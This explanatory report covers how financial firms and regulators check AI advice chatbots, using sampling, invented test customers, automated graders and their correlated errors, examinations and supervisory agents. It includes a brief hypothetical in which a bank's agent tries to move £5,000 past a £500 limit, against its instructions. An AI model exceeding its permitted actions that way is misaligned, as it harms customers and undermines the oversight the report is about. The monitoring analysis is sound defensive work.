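|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20,000 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 200 | 10,000 |

The number of checks needed depends very little on how many answers a service gives. A firm that gives 200,000 answers a year needs to check almost as many as one that gives two million, so thorough checking is much harder for small firms to afford.

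The last row is also harder to achieve than it looks, because a single bad answer among the 30,000 raises the limit to about 1.6 in 10,000. A service that fails once in 20,000 answers, half the target rate, would still have a 78% chance of at least one bad answer in the sample. The table also assumes that experts recognise every bad answer. If they catch only 40%, as the robo-adviser's reviewer did, the failure rate could still be as high as 2.5% after 300 checks that find no bad answers.

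### Finding faults that random samples miss

Bad answers often cluster. Suppose customers with old pensions ask 2% of the questions, and the service gets a quarter of those wrong because it overlooks guarantees. The fault affects 0.5% of all answers, or 10,000 a year. A random sample of 300 answers would have a 22% chance of missing the fault entirely (0.995^300) and a 34% chance of including exactly one case, which a busy team could dismiss as a one-off.

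The firm can instead sample each customer group separately (stratified sampling). If it takes 30 of its 300 checks from customers with old pensions, the chance of missing the fault falls to about 1 in 5,600. It must then weight the results by each group's share of the questions. If 8 of those 30 answers are bad and the other 270 are fine, the raw failure rate is 2.7%. But this group asks only 2% of the questions, so the estimate for the whole service is 2% × 8/30, or about 0.5%. The method's weakness is that somebody has to think of the right group in advance.

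Sampling by risk means checking more answers where mistakes are more likely or more harmful, such as those about large pension transfers or those given just after an update. This finds more bad answers per hour of checking, but the failure rate in such a sample is a poor guide to the rate across the whole service unless the firm knows how likely it was to pick each answer. Some checks should stay purely random, since these can reveal faults nobody suspected.

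When a system follows fixed rules, a tester can invent customers who fall on each side of every rule. If a rule bars share funds for anyone who needs the money within three years, she might test customers who need it in 35, 36 and 37 months. The same input always gives the same output, so she needs to run each case only once. She can't test every combination, because 40 yes-or-no rules can combine in about a trillion ways, but she can choose the combinations most likely to conflict.

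Generative AI has no list of rules to check, so testers check kinds of behaviour instead. *VerifiQuant* (2026), a study of financial calculations by language models, includes questions that a model should answer, as well as questions that lack information, are ambiguous or fall outside its scope. The researchers based their first trap questions on their own system's checks, which might have favoured that system, so they added 80 questions that five finance-trained people labelled without seeing any system's output. A firm's tests may favour its software in the same way if the people who wrote the software also invent the test customers.

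Software can also play the customer in a longer conversation. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) tests financial AI agents on simulated customers who have a hidden strategy. Two financial experts then check the simulated customers for mistakes, such as giving details the agent never asked for.

Each case needs many runs. After 20 clean ones, a chatbot could still be failing that customer up to 14% of the time.

Regression tests rerun a fixed set of cases after every change to check whether it broke anything. If the system follows fixed rules, staff can compare old and new outputs exactly and ask for an explanation of every difference. With generative AI, they have to compare pass rates, which also vary by chance. If a chatbot passes 480 of 500 cases before an update and 470 after it, the drop could easily be due to chance, so staff should rerun the cases that newly failed. They should also run the whole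 set on a schedule, in case the provider changes the model without notice. Some cases should be kept secret from the developers, who might otherwise tune the system to pass them.

| Method | Fixed rules | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Finds cases the rule-writers did not foresee | Essential, because nobody can list every possible mistake |
| Sampling by group or risk | Useful where a rule looks doubtful | Useful, especially after an update |
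| Invented customers | The best method, with one run per case | Useful, with many runs and wordings per case |
| Regression tests | Exact comparison of outputs | Comparison of pass rates |

Running 500 cases 20 times each produces 10,000 answers per update. Experts would need more than 3,000 hours to read them, which is a large part of the appeal of automated graders.

### Why graders are better at finding bad answers than counting them

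An automated grader is software, often a language model, that scores another system's outputs. *Artificial Authority*, a review of such graders in healthcare, describes one that took 22 seconds to evaluate a clinical summary, while physicians took about ten minutes.

Suppose 1% of the service's answers are bad. Its grader catches 90% of the bad ones (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the good ones (its specificity). For 100,000 answers, the results are:

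| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Good | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Only about 15% of the flagged answers are bad, for the same reason that most sepsis alerts are false. But experts who read flagged answers will find a bad one in about every six or seven, compared with one in 100 if they read answers at random.

The grader is much less useful for measuring the failure rate. It flags 5.85% of answers, nearly six times the true share of bad ones. A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 corrects for this. Let b be the true share of bad answers, F the share flagged, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The flagged answers consist of bad answers that the grader caught and good ones that it flagged by mistake:

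F = Se × b + (1 − Sp)(1 − b)

Solving for b gives:

b = (F + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here b = (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 1%, which is correct.

The firm has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a subset of answers that experts have also graded, and small errors in those estimates can greatly change the corrected failure rate. If the firm estimates specificity at 96% instead of 95%, the corrected rate comes out at 2.2%. If it estimates 94%, the corrected rate is −0.2%, which is impossible.

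Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reporting an interval that includes this uncertainty. In the notation used here, the variance of the corrected rate is roughly:

[F(1 − F)/n + (1 − b)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + b² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Suppose the grader scores n = 100,000 answers and the experts' subset contains m₀ = 1,000 good answers and m₁ = 100 bad ones. The 95% margin is then about 1.6 percentage points either way, so the true rate of bad answers could be anywhere from zero to 2.6%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the middle term, because good answers are so common that a small error in the false alarm rate outweighs the other sources of error.

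If experts checked 1,100 random answers and ignored the grader, the margin would be only about 0.6 points. Lee and colleagues show that the correction beats human checking alone under some conditions, but by their formula it does not when errors are rare and the false alarm rate is 5%. A newer method, PPI++, uses the grader to refine the estimate from the experts' sample. In this example, it would add about as much precision as 150 extra checks on top of 1,000.

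The correction may also stop working when the service changes its model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured graders by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This measure is 0.85 in the example above and zero for a grader that does no better than chance. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same correction for two models made the better model look worse. A firm therefore needs experts to grade a new subset of answers after a major update.

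### How well graders agree with experts

Automated graders do best when the criteria are specific. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that an automated grader agreed with the majority view of three physicians on 94.5% of 1,296 narrow judgements. Individual physicians agreed with a similar reference built from their colleagues' views 92.3% of the time. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, the grader and physicians used the same structured categories to assess answers to patients' questions about surgery, and agreed 93.1% of the time.

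Such averages can conceal serious weaknesses. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) used German medical documents to test six models that hospitals can run on their own computers. The models caught between 13% and 90% of the clinically harmful errors in letters to patients, depending on the model and its instructions. The version that caught 90% also raised many false alarms. Most of the models scored quality less accurately when given detailed written rules for each criterion. The audit did not cover the leading commercial models, which may do better.

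A grader can also be reliable on one criterion and poor on another. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which the best of five graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. A firm therefore can't assume that a grader which recognises false statements about pensions will also recognise an unsuitable pension.

The results in finance are less encouraging. In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade complex financial spreadsheets. Its scores had a correlation of 0.20 with experts' scores when it had only a rough scoring guide and 0.62 when it had a detailed one, but even then it consistently overrated work by AI. Experts need time to write detailed guides, some of which had up to 140 criteria. *Fund2Persona* (2026) tested a task closer to ordinary advice, asking people and language models which of two personalised answers they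 preferred. The people and models agreed 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, but this was a pilot with only 15 people, and preference is a weak test of suitability.

In law, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports enough data to calculate sensitivity and specificity. Its grader caught about 97% of the wrong answers to questions about statutes but also rejected 15% of the right ones, often because they lacked detail. If it performed the same way on the hypothetical service, it would flag about 15,800 of every 100,000 answers, and only 6% of those flagged would be bad. The human raters were two of the study's authors, who were not lawyers but had the official answers in front of them.

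Some graders are too strict and others too lenient. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of models was stricter than clinicians on safety. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four graders were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians when judging whether a model had shown appropriate uncertainty. The choice of grader can therefore change a published score. The finance study *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) used two graders that agreed on 91.6% of answers, yet switching from one to the other raised scores by four to fifteen points. The study's main comparisons had the same direction with either grader, so graders may be safer for comparing two versions of a service than for measuring how good either one is.

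### A preference for machine-written text

When Pakull and colleagues asked experts to compare discharge summaries written by doctors and by a language model, the experts preferred the doctors' version 84.6% of the time and the model's 7.4%. The automated grader in their case study chose the model's version 33.7% of the time. The researchers attribute this to a shared bias towards the style of machine-written text, because some graders favoured the text more than the model that had written it did.

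Evidence that models favour their own work is mixed. *UDA* (2025) found that some models overrated their own answers by up to 90% relative to other graders, while others underrated theirs by up to 38%. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences of style by having models grade selections from a shared list. The models' preference for their own selections disappeared when the researchers withheld who had made each one, and returned when they labelled a selection as the grader's own, even falsely. Hiding the name of the system that wrote an answer is therefore a simple precaution, though it does not remove a preference for style.

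A firm also takes a risk if it tests its grader on advice written by people and then uses it on advice written by a chatbot. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, a grader passed a test of whether it could replace a human reviewer when people had written the solutions, but failed when language models had written them. The study had few reviewers, so this evidence is tentative.

### Mistakes that the grader shares

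A grader is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the system it checks. If both treat an expired tax allowance as still valid, the grader will approve the wrong answer.

Shared mistakes can also distort the corrected failure rate. Suppose a firm's grader catches 90% of planted errors but only half of the service's real errors. If the firm uses the 90% figure to correct its results, it would estimate a failure rate of about 0.5% when the true rate is 1%. The firm should measure sensitivity on real errors wherever it can, even though at a 1% failure rate experts must read about 10,000 random answers to find 100 of them.

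Adding a second grader can help less than one might expect, because graders can make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested graders that chose the better of two answers. They calculated how many independent graders a panel of n graders was equivalent to as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between the graders' errors. Ten graders, made by running five small models with two sets of instructions each, had a correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent graders.

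If two graders each miss 10% of bad answers and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss 1% of them. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.56, they will both miss about 6%. Nobody has shown that the correlation is this high for financial advice, but a firm should measure it before relying on agreement between models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so better graders may not solve the problem.

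Using a different kind of software as the grader doesn't guarantee independence either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with two cheaper models that return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much but were not significantly more accurate in most comparisons. When one of the cheaper models, Jev, was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Passing uncertain cases from a cheaper model to a more expensive one saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader. Some of the shared errors may reflect noisy human ratings, since the study counted any departure from those ratings as a mistake.

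Human graders also disagree with one another, and every language model in these studies could read far more answers than the experts could. A firm that refuses to use language models as graders because they are imperfect will leave nearly all of its answers unread. The loss of independence becomes dangerous when the firm stops human checks because the model's grading results look good.

### A layered design and its costs

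*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends that financial firms combine language-model graders with fixed checks and expert review, keep the grader on one version, and send cases of strong disagreement to experts. For the hypothetical service, simple software could first check every answer against facts that have one correct value, such as tax allowances and fund charges. This software does not share a language model's mistakes, but someone must keep its data up to date.

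The table assumes that an expert costs £45 an hour, or £15 per answer, and that the automated grader costs 3p per answer. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* reports a cost close to the grader's, three cents per document, for the simpler task of sorting hospital notes with a language model.

| Layer | Amount | Expert hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated grader | All 2 million answers | 0 | £60,000 |
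| Expert review of the riskiest flagged answers | 6,000 | 2,000 | £90,000 |
| Random sample, whether flagged or not | 3,000 | 1,000 | £45,000 |
| Extra checks on 20 small customer groups | 600 | 200 | £9,000 |
| Maintaining and reviewing invented customers | 500 cases | 500 | £22,500 |
| Total | | 3,700 | £226,500 |

This is about 11p per answer, plus the cost of building the software. Checking every answer by hand would cost £30 million. Even reviewing just the roughly 117,000 flagged answers would cost nearly £1.8 million, so the firm has to choose which ones to read.

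The random sample is the firm's best measure of the failure rate. If 1% of answers are bad, the sample will estimate that rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. It also shows some of the bad answers that the grader misses, provided the experts grade each answer before they see the grader's result. If money is short, the firm should cut the review of flagged answers before this sample.

At a failure rate of 1%, the experts would find roughly 1,000 of the year's 20,000 bad answers. They can help the customers whose bad answers they miss only by tracing each mistake they find to its cause. For example, if they find one answer that overlooked a pension guarantee, the firm can search its records for everyone else who asked about an old pension, correct the advice and add the case to its regression tests.

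## How do regulators check that firms supervise their systems?

A firm may tell its regulator that experts review samples of its chatbot's answers, that staff trace every mistake to its cause and that somebody can switch the system off. Examiners have to check these claims, often in a few weeks and largely from the firm's own records.

Examiners of securities firms can use IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026). According to Regulation Tomorrow, the toolkit has three layers: areas that may need attention; questions on governance and risk management, outsourcing, disclosure, and recordkeeping and reporting; and suggested indicators for tracking how firms use AI. The toolkit is non-binding, so a poor answer to its questions has legal consequences only if it reveals a breach of another rule.

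### An examination, question by question

Examiners first decide how closely to look at a system. Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services* lists the toolkit's three factors for this decision: the nature and complexity of the system, the level of human oversight, and the possible effects on clients, the market and the firm. The chatbot that gives two million answers a year would get close scrutiny on all three, because it is a language model, customers read its answers before any employee does, and one flaw can affect thousands of people. A tool that transcribes staff meetings would get much less attention, though a very large firm may face closer scrutiny even for low-risk uses.

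The table paraphrases three of the questions. Those on governance and disclosure come from Mondaq. The one on suppliers is based on an interview that Kris Nathanail, IOSCO's director for standards development, gave to IA (2026), the trade body for British investment managers. The other two columns show how an examiner might tell a good answer from a formality.

| Question | Paper exercise | Useful evidence |
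|---|---|---|
| Does governance fit the firm's uses of AI, with enough skilled people to test and monitor them? | A policy, and minutes in which a committee "noted" a report | One real mistake traced from discovery to correction, and a record of hours spent checking |
| Can the firm show how it chose its supplier and monitors the model? | The supplier's certificate and a signed contract | Criteria written before the choice, the firm's own tests, and repeat tests after updates |
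| Is the firm open enough with clients about its use of AI? | "We may use AI" in the terms and conditions | What clients were told, compared with the system's logs |

The firm's plan called for 3,700 hours of expert checking a year. If timesheets show only 900, the firm is not following its plan. The examiners could then pick one bad answer, such as one that overlooked a pension guarantee, and ask who learned of it, who decided what to do, and how many other customers the firm contacted. A firm that followed up on the error should be able to answer quickly.

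Nathanail also expects firms to show that they can "kill" an AI system if necessary. The best evidence is a record of a drill, including how long the shutdown took and what customers saw in the meantime.

Nathanail thinks firms should focus on asking the right questions before they buy from a supplier, because the firm still decides which data the model can access and how to use its output.

A disclosure can be literally true and still mislead. If the firm advertised that "experts review our answers", most customers would assume that somebody had read theirs, but the firm's logs would show that experts read about 9,600 of the two million answers, or fewer than one in 200.

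Examiners should choose the cases themselves, because a firm asked for examples will supply good ones. They could name a customer and a date, and give the firm until the next morning to produce the question, the answer, the model version and any review.

Nathanail says the indicators are more useful to regulators for following changes across the market over time than for overseeing a single firm. IA mentions the number of uses, the share of pilots that become full services, and the reasons other pilots fail. These figures need interpretation, because a firm that launches 19 of its 20 pilots may choose its projects well or may have tests that are too easy to pass.

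### Asking everyone

According to IOSCO, supervisors use surveys infrequently. The Bank of England and the FCA run one of the longer series. The fourth edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October. Of 196 respondents, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, but the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys.

Some coverage went further than the data allow, such as The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), which reported that 86% of "firms" now use AI. The survey was voluntary, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) noted, and firms that use AI may be more willing to answer. If the regulators had invited a hypothetical 400 firms, the share of those firms using AI could be anywhere from 42% to 93%, depending on how many of the firms that did not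 reply use it.

Large firms also dominate the results. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems and 62% of the highly material ones. Figures that count systems therefore largely reflect those ten firms and are a poor guide to small advisers.

The survey found that 80% of firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, but only 2% of respondents had given agents broad autonomy. Hong Kong's securities regulator found a much lower rate of adoption in July and August. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* (2026) reports that of 20 large financial groups, 30% had adopted agents and another 25% were piloting them. Hong Kong's biggest groups may be more cautious, but the two regulators may also have counted different things as agents. The FSB found that authorities lacked agreed definitions of AI and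 struggled to compare figures across countries.

Regulators can use a survey to find out which suppliers many firms share. A survey is a poor way to judge whether firms supervise their systems well, because a firm can report having a stop switch that it never tests.

### Watching a trial

The FCA can observe a system more closely in AI Live Testing, where firms try out AI in real markets with support from the regulator and its technical partner, Advai. A separate service, the Supercharged Sandbox, is for firms that are still experimenting. The first group joined Live Testing in October 2025, according to Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's advanced analytics and data science unit. Eight more firms followed in April 2026, including Barclays, Experian, UBS and the part of Lloyds that owns Scottish Widows (Jones, 2026, *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing*). Their projects included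 targeted support for investors, explanations of credit scores and the detection of money laundering.

A trial lets the regulator ask how a firm will monitor its system before many customers depend on it. The FCA used some of what it learned from testing with firms in the examples it published in October. In *FS25/5* (2025), which summarised 67 responses to the original proposal, the FCA promised an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. The evaluation would be most useful if it reported what problems the trials revealed and whether the firms fixed them.

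The trials are a poor guide to ordinary practice because firms apply to join, the FCA selects them, and they know that it is watching. A firm that released a chatbot hastily and wants to avoid scrutiny has little reason to apply.

### Using the same questions for every insurer

American insurance regulators are trying out a more structured method. In a model bulletin issued in December 2023, their national association, the NAIC, asked insurers to keep a written programme for governing AI and listed what an examiner may request. The bulletin applies only in states that adopt it, and more than 20 have.

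In March 2026, 12 states began piloting the NAIC's AI Systems Evaluation Tool. The tool has four parts, in which an insurer reports how much it uses AI, describes its governance, gives details of its high-risk systems, and explains what data its models use (Foley, *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, 2026). Regulators can adapt the questions as answers come in. NAIC (2026) says that states are using the tool in reviews of insurers' finances, reviews of how they treat customers, and more general inquiries.

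An insurer can describe its governance in a narrative or a checklist. A checklist is easier to compare across 12 states, but an insurer can tick "yes" beside a question about monitoring for drift without explaining what it measures or who reads the results. A narrative is harder to fake but takes an examiner more time and skill to read. Regulators could require a checklist from every insurer and a narrative for high-risk systems.

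The tool has no legal force of its own. Commissioner Humphreys said that the association could not make any state take part, and an insurers' trade body argued against a model law (NAIC, 2025). States planned to use their examination powers to keep insurers' answers confidential, which may encourage insurers to be frank but limits what customers can learn. Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) reported that surveys of the companies would run until 30 September and that a revised version of the tool was due for public comment that month.

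State bank examiners have a similar optional framework, which covers even firms that say they use no AI. According to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*, such a firm could still have to produce lists of its software, vendors and approved tools, along with records of recent changes to its platforms. A supplier may have added AI in a routine update, or employees may be using a chatbot without permission.

### Sending in an auditor, or waiting for a report

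Regulators can also use outside experts. Under section 166 of Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act, the FCA can require a firm to commission a report from an expert, or appoint the expert itself, at the firm's expense. An expert reviewing the chatbot might grade 300 randomly chosen answers without seeing the firm's grades. This would be a much stronger check than a routine audit that confirms the firm has a testing policy.

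An audit's result depends heavily on who sets its scope. New York's bias audits, for example, do not cover whether hiring software picks good workers. An auditor who hopes for repeat business from the firm also has a reason to be lenient, so the regulator should approve the auditor, set the questions and receive the report directly. The OCC's November framework for American bank examiners (OCC, 2026) includes a section on internal audit and independent challenge. Internal auditors know the systems better than outsiders do, but they also have a reason to be lenient because the firm pays them.

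Firms send incident reports to the regulator between examinations. In October the FCA said that firms will have to report serious AI failures and near-misses under the rules that already cover other major incidents. Rusu called near-miss reporting for AI agents a regulatory priority. For example, if an agent tries to transfer £5,000 and the bank's £500 limit blocks it, the customer loses nothing, but a bank without such a limit would want to know that the agent did not follow its instructions.

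The number of near-misses a bank reports is a bad measure of safety. If one bank reports 30 and another reports two, the second may have better agents, or it may not be looking for near-misses. To compare them, the regulator would need to know how many actions each bank's agents took and how staff discovered each near-miss. It should also avoid penalising the first bank for reporting 30, because the bank may then report fewer the next year. American pilots can report near-misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them, whereas banks report to the FCA, which could fine them.

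### What these methods miss

An examiner who tested a chatbot in March may know little about the version that customers use in December. The FCA says agentic systems need "continuous, conditional assurance", according to The Paypers. This could mean that a firm may let an agent act alone only while the agent keeps passing a fixed set of tests, and must restrict it whenever the model changes until it passes them again.

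Examiners may have no authority over a supplier that changes a firm's system. OSFI, the Canadian supervisor, notes that most AI and cloud providers fall outside regulation, which limits what can be known about how likely a failure is and how far it could spread. In Britain, the Treasury can bring a supplier under the financial regulators' direct oversight by designating it a critical third party.

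Regulators who review firms one at a time also miss their dependence on the same suppliers. In the British survey, the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported with such providers. The three largest model suppliers accounted for 54% of the relationships with model suppliers. Firms described many of their cloud providers as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving, according to Lewis Silkin. Each firm might satisfy an examiner that it could cope with losing its provider for a day, but the loss could still be serious if 50 firms suffered it at once.

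Regulators are also short of people who can do this work. The FCA oversees the conduct of roughly 35,500 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up*. If it had 50 AI specialists and each examined one firm a month, they would need 59 years to examine every firm once. About 60,000 legal and accounting businesses will come under the FCA's anti-money-laundering supervision in 2028. Nathanail says that securities regulators "will never out-innovate the market".

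### Supervising with AI agents

The FCA wants to supervise firms partly by using AI itself. Mills recommended an "agentic supervisory model", in which AI tools would help with authorisation, supervision and enforcement. Pinsent Masons reports that human supervisors would stay in the loop and keep responsibility. The FCA has since said it wants to become an "agentic regulator", according to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026). This would put it ahead of most of its peers, since most regulators that answered IOSCO's survey did not use AI to monitor firms, and only a few had tools that worked in real time.

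One of the FCA's projects is a "market first responder" agent to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report their trades in wholesale markets. The FCA's *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* says the regulator handles a billion rows of data a day and wants to tackle market abuse faster. The agent should also free supervisors for more complex work. Other tools will help oversee the 60,000 new businesses and read documents that firms send. In August 2026 the FCA gave firms machine-readable access to its rulebook, and it is working on similar channels for collecting data.

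The FCA would expect a firm using such an agent to define the agent's purpose, test it, monitor it and name someone accountable for it. The same steps make sense for the FCA. It should first decide whether the agent will only select firms for a person to examine or also contact firms and close cases, because wrongly closing a case does more damage than giving it the wrong priority.

The FCA could start by testing the agent on past cases of market abuse, but its records contain little information about the abuse it missed, just as a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could also add invented trading patterns to the test data, including some that its own experts find hard to spot.

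Suppose that 90 of the 9,000 firms have a serious problem, and that the agent catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Supervisors would receive about 520 alerts, 72 of them correct. The other 18 firms with problems would be among the nearly 8,500 that the agent had cleared. Supervisors visiting cleared firms at random would find one of these 18 about once in every 470 visits, so planting test cases would be a much cheaper way to measure what the agent misses. The FCA should publish the test results, but not the patterns used in the test cases.

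The FCA's agent, like an automated grader, could make the same mistakes as the systems it checks. The FCA should therefore know which models firms' compliance software runs on and test whether its agent misses the same suspicious trades as that software.

A firm that the agent flags needs to know why and be able to correct bad data. The FCA plans to keep human decision-making at the core of its regulatory actions, according to Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation*. This protects firms only if the person making the decision looks at the evidence before writing to them. Mills adds that the FCA must set its tolerances so that closer monitoring does not discourage innovation or sensible risk-taking.

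The FCA answers to Parliament and the courts, and no financial regulator can fine it if its agent fails. Parliament and the courts usually become involved after something has gone wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good reason for a public body to have outsiders test its software before that happens.

### Are the existing rules enough?

In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee concluded that the "wait and see" approach to AI taken by Britain's financial authorities was exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. Its inquiry, opened in February 2025, received 84 written submissions and correspondence from six large AI and cloud providers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026).

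The Committee wanted the FCA to explain by the end of the year how its consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers must understand their systems. It also urged the FCA and the Bank to run stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by automated systems. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reported both requests. The Stack's *Is regulatory opacity chilling AI adoption in financial services* reported that the Committee also criticised the authorities for not using their new powers over AI and cloud suppliers.

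The regulators argued that they already had suitable rules. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* explains that the FCA considered its rulebook flexible enough for AI and cited the Consumer Duty as an example. David Geale, an FCA executive director, told the Committee that individuals were "on the hook" if AI harmed consumers. The PRA had written its 2023 principles on model risk with AI in mind. Industry had also told the Bank and the PRA that existing frameworks did not block safe adoption of AI, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

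Firms told both the Committee and the Bank that they wanted clearer guidance. Some told the Committee that uncertainty had a "chilling effect" on advanced uses of AI, and firms asked the Bank for practical guidance and closer scrutiny of third-party models and data. Regulators could explain the rules much better without changing them.

In April, the Committee published replies from the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA. The Bank and PRA have made AI adoption a core supervisory priority, so supervisors will raise it regularly with firms. The FCA published its examples in October, before the Committee's deadline, and is building six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work. Rathi told the Committee on 13 October that the FCA was not asking for new powers yet and would fully use its existing ones, including those under competition and consumer law.

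The regulators have the better argument about duties inside firms. A new rule requiring firms to supervise their AI would add little to the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, and examiners can already ask every question in IOSCO's toolkit. The Committee's argument is stronger on suppliers and the financial system as a whole, because the Consumer Duty does not oblige a model provider to fix a fault that affects 50 banks.

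The FCA expects each firm to stress-test its AI and keep a fallback, but tests of individual firms cannot show how their plans would interact. In a joint exercise, regulators could ask 50 firms what they would do if the most popular model failed for two days, or if their systems all recommended selling the same fund within an hour. If 30 of them planned to switch to the same backup provider, the regulators could ask that provider whether it could take them all at once.
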